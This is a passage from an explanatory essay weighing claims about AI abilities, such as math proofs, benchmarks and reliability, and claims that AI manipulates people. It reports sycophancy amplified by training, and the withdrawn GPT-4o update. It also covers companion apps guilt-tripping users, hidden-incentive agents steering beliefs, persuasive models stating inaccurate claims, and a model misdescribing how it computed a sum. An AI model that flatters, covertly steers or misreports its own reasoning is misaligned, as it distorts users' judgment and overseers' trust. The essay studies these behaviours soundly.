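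Even among leading models, the ranking depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a combined index of mathematics tests. It scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

### Why "it predicts words" sets no limit

The phrase describes how text leaves the system, one token at a time. Any text can come out this way. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

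p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This holds for any source of text, including a great mathematician. "It predicts the next word" is therefore true of both a system that writes brilliant proofs and one that writes nonsense, so it does not help anyone tell them apart.

The hard part is getting the probabilities right. To give the correct continuation of "the 1,000th prime number is" a high probability, a program must either have stored the answer, 7919, or work it out. It can't have stored the next line of a proof that nobody has written, so it must work that out.

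The limits of language models come from their size, their training and the computation they can do before choosing a token. That computation is roughly fixed for each token, which is one reason models do better when they write out intermediate steps first. Anyone who wants to show that a model cannot do something has to argue from limits like these or test the model.

### What AI had done by late 2026

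The strongest evidence against a sweeping denial comes from mathematics, because a computer can check the result. In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a handful of questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explained that the agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) stated that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 more translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

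Credit is disputed. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and that OpenAI started after hearing rumors of a breakthrough. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions with its coding tool, and said he got no answer. OpenAI has denied seeing the pair's work. The dispute matters a great deal for who deserves the prize but less for what AI can do, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had also used AI extensively.

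On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. In November, Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

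The models did to some extent recombine what mathematicians had already published, as a defender of the parrot metaphor can point out. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite tricks in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But Sauer also described his own work as using it in unexpected contexts. The mathematician Terence Tao places AI solutions on a spectrum, from copying a solution in the training data toward combining known techniques in ways that can count as real research. Models recombine existing work along much of that spectrum, including the part where mathematicians work.

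A different objection is that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. One success refutes "AI cannot do this", but checking "AI usually cannot do this" requires a success rate. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems in advance, all open in August 2026 and many of them hard, and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. A skeptic could therefore correctly say that the public models of that time failed on nearly all such problems at that price, although most mathematicians would also fail on nearly all of them.

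Someone may also deny that the proofs are useful. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, conceded in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. He expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to eventually find practical uses for some of them. A person can doubt this forecast without doubting the proofs.

### A benchmark that went from 5% to 97.6%

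FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows how quickly a denial of capability can go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model being tested can run code while it works, and then submits a short program that returns its answer.

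When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

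The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so the 97.6% score means 40 of the 41 private problems were solved. The errors probably lowered the early scores, but not by much. Even if they caused the first models to fail all 19 faulty problems, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 8% on the sound problems.

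Memorization does not explain the rise either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-back problems and 25% of those OpenAI could access, though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem, so it solved nearly all of the held-back ones.

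### Long software tasks

For software, researchers often measure the length of the tasks an agent can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organization METR introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. The best model of early 2025 reached about 50 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, it would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026. When the researchers required 80% success, the tasks a model could manage were several times shorter.

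GPT-6 Astra's 17 hours of work on the Navier–Stokes proof were also a long software task, because a Lean proof is a program. But those hours are machine time, so they aren't comparable with METR's figures, which measure how long a person would need. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, which is impressive but still more than a quarter short of full marks.

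A company's description of what its agents built needs more scrutiny when no automatic checker exists. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used one such claim to argue for independent evaluation. "Build an operating system" could mean a demonstration that starts up once or a product that people can use for years, so this kind of claim also needs a stated standard of success.

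### The ceiling and the floor

Mathematical records are evidence of the best an AI system can do. A person deciding whether to let one answer patients' questions needs to know the worst it does on easy tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI models answer easy questions. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four, where each group poses the same kind of problem with different details. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% by the stricter standard, which requires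 16 correct answers in a row.

These results support a narrower denial, that even the best models of November 2026 do not get easy questions right every time. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

The test does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of the questions they tried, and the researchers had already dropped questions that too many people failed. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 right in a row. The researchers also chose questions that at least one older model had answered wrong, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors.

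Small error rates add up over a long job, as in the example of the intruder who needs 20 correct steps. If a job has 100 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent also checks each step, catches nine errors out of ten, and redoes the step until it passes the check, only about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the chance of success rises to about 90%. This works only if the agent can undo its mistakes, which is possible when it can rerun a failed test but not when it has already sent an email.

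In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar arithmetic to argue that models that produce one token at a time must drift from the right answer as the text gets longer. The argument depends on the assumption that a model cannot recover from its errors. Models that reason at length often do recover, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if they couldn't.

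Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions rather than occur independently. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 49% of the groups, but it did so in 80.5%. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Running the same question again doesn't help with those errors, so an agent needs another way to check, such as a test, a second tool or a person.

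### When nobody can easily check the answer

The proof assistant Lean is nearly the ideal checker. An AI system that uses it can fail a thousand times and submit only the attempt that passed, so its best attempt matters far more than its worst. Checkable tasks are also easier to train on, because software can score the answers automatically. Most work can't be checked this way, because no program can certify that a strategy is wise or that a research question was worth asking.

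Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. First Proof's results are consistent with this, since the systems' proofs were often correct but their explanations remained weak.

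This is probably the best-supported denial available in late 2026. Kapoor and colleagues still call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

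The evidence for the chasm is weaker than the evidence about mathematics. Grades for open-ended work depend on reviewers' judgment, and a rejection shows that a paper fell below their standard. It doesn't measure how far AI has come. Anyone repeating the claim in 2027 should first look for newer tests.

### Performance and understanding

None of these results settles whether language models understand anything, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what happened inside the system that wrote it. But researchers can now look inside these systems, and their findings are relevant to some versions of the dispute.

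In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, then altered those patterns to see how the output changed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered Sacramento. When writing rhyming verse, the model activated candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the line that would end with one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line differently.

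So a program that outputs one word at a time can plan several words ahead, and it can reach an answer through an intermediate fact instead of retrieving the whole answer from memory. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models only string together words that often occur near each other. It is weaker evidence about models in general, since the researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

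The same study also provides some evidence for the skeptics' view. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation was plausible text about addition, but it did not describe the method the model had used.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a deeper failure. A small model of the same general type, trained on simulated planetary orbits, learned to predict them very accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A small model trained only on orbits is very different from GPT-6 Astra, but the experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without grasping the underlying rules.

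Whether a model has grasped a particular rule therefore has to be tested case by case. If "understanding" means using information correctly in unfamiliar situations, models understand a good deal, but unevenly. Kelly and colleagues found that 8% of wrong answers were failures of this kind, in which a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of attending to the detail that had changed. Finding "Texas" inside a model does not show that it understands if understanding requires conscious experience or an intention to communicate, as in the argument behind the parrot metaphor.

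### Signs that a denial is out of date

A reader can often spot an outdated denial without knowing the latest results:

- It names no system or date, or it relies on a model that has since been replaced. Tier 4 scores went from 38% to 97.6% within a few model generations.
- Its main evidence is a famous blunder. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, examines the social function of passing such answers around. Anyone can check in a minute whether a current model still makes the mistake, though a single correct answer doesn't prove that it always will.
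- It infers the limit from the mechanism, as in "it predicts words, so it cannot reason", and cites no test of reasoning.
- The line moves after every success. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that people were mocking leading models a few years ago because they could not reliably multiply. By mid-2025 models were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and a year later they were solving open problems. A skeptic might now say that AI only finds counterexamples, but these made up just 21% of OpenAI's October results.
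- It says "never", and the speaker cannot name a result that would change their mind.

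## Checking the claim that AI manipulates people

Warnings about AI's harms can be as vague as denials of its abilities. "AI manipulates people" may mean that chatbots win arguments, that they flatter their users, that a company has built an app people struggle to leave, or that a model steers someone toward an undisclosed goal. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For instance, a debating experiment can't show whether lonely people come to depend on companion chatbots, which play the role of a friend or partner.

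### Whether manipulation requires intent

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted the competing definitions by four criteria:

- **Incentives:** influencing people raises the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
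- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change what they believe, want or do.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off without the influence.

Each criterion is unreliable when used alone. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never do so, because it had too little training to discover that manipulation is rewarded. A system without any incentive may still manipulate, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it trained on. Identifying harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad, and people with different politics will judge differently. Changing people's beliefs on purpose isn't enough to count as manipulation either, since a mathematics tutor is supposed to do that.

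The most disputed part of defining manipulation is whether it requires intent. Without that requirement, a system that stumbles on an exploitative action once, while trying things at random, counts as a manipulator. Including intent means having to measure it. One proposed test checks whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it, but researchers have no reliable way to find out what a language model foresees. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use a minimal notion of intent, which implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status and doesn't excuse its designers.

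They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. A reply, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), keeps the thin notion of intent but warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. A guilt trip, for example, can work on a person who sees exactly what is going on. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), however, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. The choice of definition has practical consequences because European Union law bans some manipulative techniques.

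People often say both that AI intends nothing and that it manipulates people. These claims contradict each other if manipulation requires a human-like intention in the machine, but they are consistent if the intention can belong to the company or if a systematic pattern of exploitation is enough to count as manipulation.

Manipulative behavior can arise without anyone planning it. Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. This trait evolved because plants that fooled more wasps left more offspring. Training can work on software in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender that a company trains to maximize viewing time. It may steer people into very long series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours. The program can do this without any concept of regret,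 because training strengthens whatever kept people watching.

Some AI systems do more than repeat rewarded behavior. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but has no human-like intentions, motives or moral responsibility. If a seller tells such a system to sell insurance, and it finds that frightening people increases sales, it can frighten them on purpose in the thin sense that it does so to reach its goal.

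### How training turns approval into flattery

Sycophancy is the best-understood example of a language model learning a habit that exploits people. It begins with raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues examined such comparisons collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

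The company then trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices. A standard formula for this is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose the answer that agrees with it over the one that corrects it. The formula then scores the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher.

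Next, the company trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Say the model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before this training. With β = 1, it will agree 39% of the time. With β = 5, it will agree 76% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

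By the same arithmetic, if raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, β = 5 cuts agreement from 30% to about 5%. If the model almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the models' behavior shifted in every setup they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse.

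Companies make choices at nearly every step. They choose and instruct the raters, decide how much each source of reward counts and how strongly training optimizes for reward, and pick the tests a model must pass before release. The preference for agreement comes from users, but companies decide how to use it.

Several of these choices went wrong together in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot's new memory feature made the effect stronger. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's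 style, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive friendliness. It launched the update because the other results looked good, then withdrew it after three days.

Engagement goals can add to the problem even when a company never trains a model to keep people talking. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their ratings and "usage patterns". If people come back more often to a flattering version, a company that counts return visits as success will tend to keep that version. Carroll and colleagues worry most about systems that companies optimize for users' behavior over long periods. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single video, but one optimized for what users do next month has many chances to influence them.

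### What a shift of ten percentage points means

In most persuasion experiments, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and researchers compare the averages of different groups. If people who talked to a persuasive chatbot average 58 afterwards and a control group averages 50, the effect is eight percentage points. Everyone who talked to the chatbot may have moved by eight points, or a fifth of them may have moved by 40 and the rest not at all, so the effect does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

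Relative figures sound larger than absolute ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) found that one set of instructions made chatbots 27% more persuasive than another, an increase from 8.3 to 10.6 points on the 100-point scale.

In experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies. The most successful strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two techniques that psychologists have recommended for human campaigners: reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's personal experiences.

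Some commonly feared sources of persuasion also had small effects. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to raised the effect by only 0.4 points, and ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. The researchers got a larger gain by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most, then sending that reply. This simple method added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, and made one model, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

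Methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The researchers used a model to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of these methods would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

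The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. A model told to give many facts apparently includes false ones because it runs short of true ones.

Whether any of this was manipulation depends on the definition. Giving people reasons appeals to their judgment, and the intention to persuade came from the researchers. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when listeners can't detect false claims, and later work suggests that they mostly can't.

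### AI against champion debaters

A chatbot that moves opinions by ten points could still be less persuasive than a good human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by comparing AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 5.9 points less than the AI did.

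The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved a little, but not significantly. The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its advantage over them fell to zero.

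The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, for both people and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was false.

In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence relative to a control group, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

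AI that changes people's opinions may not change their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments on this question. The later debating paper cites work showing that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate, but that its effects on attitudes and behavior may be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are worse at producing political action.

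In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to nearly the same degree. In a follow-up with 1,711 people, telling the chatbot to be sycophantic or persuasive made no difference.

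These results conflict less than they seem to. In the knowledge study, people were looking up facts, and the persuasive chatbot argued for a side the researchers picked at random, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out in the averages. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary use of a chatbot for political research is about as safe as using a search engine, but that a chatbot set up to persuade people usually changes their opinions.

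### Experiments on flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also in *Science*). The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault, using only posts where the community had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

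The researchers then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. In related experiments with invented quarrels, participants' judgments did not differ significantly depending on whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, or whether they thought a person had written it.

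That last finding suggests that less anthropomorphic language would not solve the problem, at least for sycophancy, because a chatbot can apparently flatter someone into feeling blameless even when it sounds like a machine.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence of harm. In the invented quarrels, the comparison answer agreed with the Reddit users that the person was in the wrong, so the difference between the groups reflects the effects of both flattery and criticism. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and the "dependence" in the title refers to a stated wish to use the chatbot again.

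Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that gave several points of view without taking sides. Participants discussed personal matters with their assigned chatbot every other day, while a control group used no chatbot.

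By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference is a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility.

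In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Given the choice, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, and training amplifies this preference.

### Dependence, delusions and self-harm

The most serious claims about manipulation concern people who developed delusions, withdrew from other people or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. Some of their families have sued. These claims rest on several kinds of evidence, which support very different conclusions.

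Case reports describe what happened to one person. They can show that a harm is possible, and a transcript can show what a chatbot wrote, such as repeated agreement with a delusion. A case is more convincing if the person had no earlier symptoms, improved after they stopped using the chatbot and got worse after they resumed. But cases can't show how common a harm is, or what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would have about 108,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have used a chatbot shortly before they died. Other users would be alive only because a chatbot had persuaded them to get help, but case reports don't include them.

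According to surveys that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures are a good reason to want chatbots that respond well to people in crisis, but they aren't evidence that chatbots caused the crises, because people already in distress look for somebody to talk to. To find out whether chatbots cause such crises, researchers would have to record people's mental health before they started using a chatbot and follow them for months.

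Randomized trials can establish cause, but only for what the researchers assign at random. In a four-week trial published in March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different modes, such as text or voice. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it longer.

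Trials are also too small to detect rare, severe harms. If nobody in a group of n people suffers a harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. The groups in the three-week sycophancy study had around 340 people each, so even if nobody in a group had developed a delusion, the true rate could have been nearly 1 in 100. No trial yet run is large enough to detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000, which would still be 12,000 of ChatGPT's users. Researchers also could not ethically give vulnerable people a chatbot that encourages delusions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which lists AI-associated psychosis among the possible consequences of manipulation, cautions that experiments on manipulation must avoid lasting harm to participants.

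Companies could test this much better, because they already run a trial whenever they try out a new model on a random share of their users, often with far more participants than any university can recruit. If they compared signs of crisis among users of the old and new versions and published the results, outsiders could learn whether a more sycophantic model makes crises more frequent.

The evidence about how companion apps are designed is stronger than the evidence that they make people ill. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps often answered a user's goodbye with an appeal to guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation much longer, partly by making them angry or curious. Such replies fit most definitions of manipulation, but the findings don't show that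 anyone became ill.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that sycophantic chatbots distort people's judgment of their own quarrels, and some evidence that they make people view their social lives slightly more negatively. Given the mechanism, chatbots have probably worsened some people's delusions or suicidal thoughts, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Small, fading effects and a huge audience

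A skeptic can accept all the experimental results so far and still think the alarm is overblown. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children. Participants in such studies also had a reason to keep reading, whereas few people outside an experiment will argue about housing policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the people in the 2025 experiments were all in the UK, were paid, and knew from a briefing that they were in a study.

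Comparing AI with human persuaders also makes its influence less mysterious. If an AI beats a debating champion only because it writes faster, it has no special power over minds. Advertisers, preachers and canvassers have always changed people's opinions, and earlier generations feared that novels, radio and television would be impossible to resist. On this view, panic about manipulative chatbots is the latest of many similar panics about persuasion.

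The AI's effect did fade, but the human persuaders' effect faded further, to 0.4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation is also a poor model of what worries people about AI companions and advisers, which users choose to consult several times a week. In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI. Speed also matters a great deal when one program can hold a million conversations at once. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Campaigns can benefit from such shifts even if most voters never experience them.

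The severe cases are too poorly measured to dismiss as a moral panic. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the technical community has paid these risks too little attention. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to mental health or thinking skills, including two on addiction. Their keyword search would have missed some papers, and it left out medical journals. They also point out that companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

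The skeptics are probably right to doubt that today's chatbots can brainwash people politically on a mass scale, because that would take long conversations that few people want to have. Their argument is much weaker for personal advice, because people do want those conversations and prefer the version that flatters them.

### Telling the kinds of influence apart

One case can belong to several of the categories below. A companion app may flatter because of its training and guilt-trip people because its makers wrote that into its instructions. Deception doesn't require false statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to stop a friend from flying by telling them about real plane crashes.

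Goal-directed manipulation is the hardest to establish, because behavior learned in training can look like a plan. A useful test is to change which tactics succeed and see whether the system adapts. There is some evidence that such manipulation can work when someone sets it up. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs when they asked for everyday advice.

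| Kind of influence | Question to ask | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Does the person know that the system is trying to change their mind, and can they check its reasons? | A disclosed purpose, fact-checked transcripts, and a control group |
| Deception | Does the system create a false belief although it has the correct information? | Correct answers to the same question in other settings, or reasoning records that contain the truth |
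| Sycophancy | Does the answer change when only the user's opinion changes? | The same question asked with opposite opinions attached, and with none |
| Exploitative design | Does the company gain from use that people themselves don't want? | The time users say they want to spend compared with the time they do spend, and the measures by which the company judges a new version |
| Goal-directed manipulation | Does the system pick tactics because they advance a goal hidden from the user? | Experiments that vary the goal, or make a tactic stop working, and record whether the system adapts |

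## Measuring what the public believes and whether wording changes it

Casey Newton feared that people who read AI skeptics would conclude that nothing much was coming. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji feared that human-like wording would direct readers' attention to a program and away from the company that built it. Both fears are about what ordinary readers come to believe, which surveys and experiments can test. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, but they usually publish the answers separately for each question, which doesn't show how many people think AI is both unintelligent and dangerous.

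### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when someone gives it a prompt. Of these, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. The correct answer, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next, was chosen by 28%. The other 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on the blog of the education scholar Punya Mishra, who analyzed the data after the pollsters published it.

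People who used chatbots regularly did no better. Among them, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. In the whole sample, only about half knew that chatbots can make things up. Another 21% took "hallucination" literally, to mean that the AI creates images in its mind. The post suggests that people who imagine a database will trust a chatbot's answers too much. That's plausible, but testing it would require comparing how much the people who gave each answer trust AI.

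The question measures knowledge of how chatbots work and gives little evidence of how capable people think they are. The 66% of Americans who chose the database or script answer don't necessarily think AI is unintelligent, because a person who thinks a chatbot retrieves the exact answer may have more confidence in it than an engineer does. The correct answer is ambiguous too, because "it guesses the next word" is both a fair description of the mechanism and a favorite phrase of people who deny that AI is intelligent.

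Other pollsters have come closer to measuring how many people deny that AI has a particular mental trait. In September 2025 Verasight asked 353 Americans whether their main AI assistant has intentions. According to Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 47% said it probably or definitely does not, 37% said it probably or definitely does, and 16% were not sure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, which is too large to say much about the 10-point gap between the two sides.

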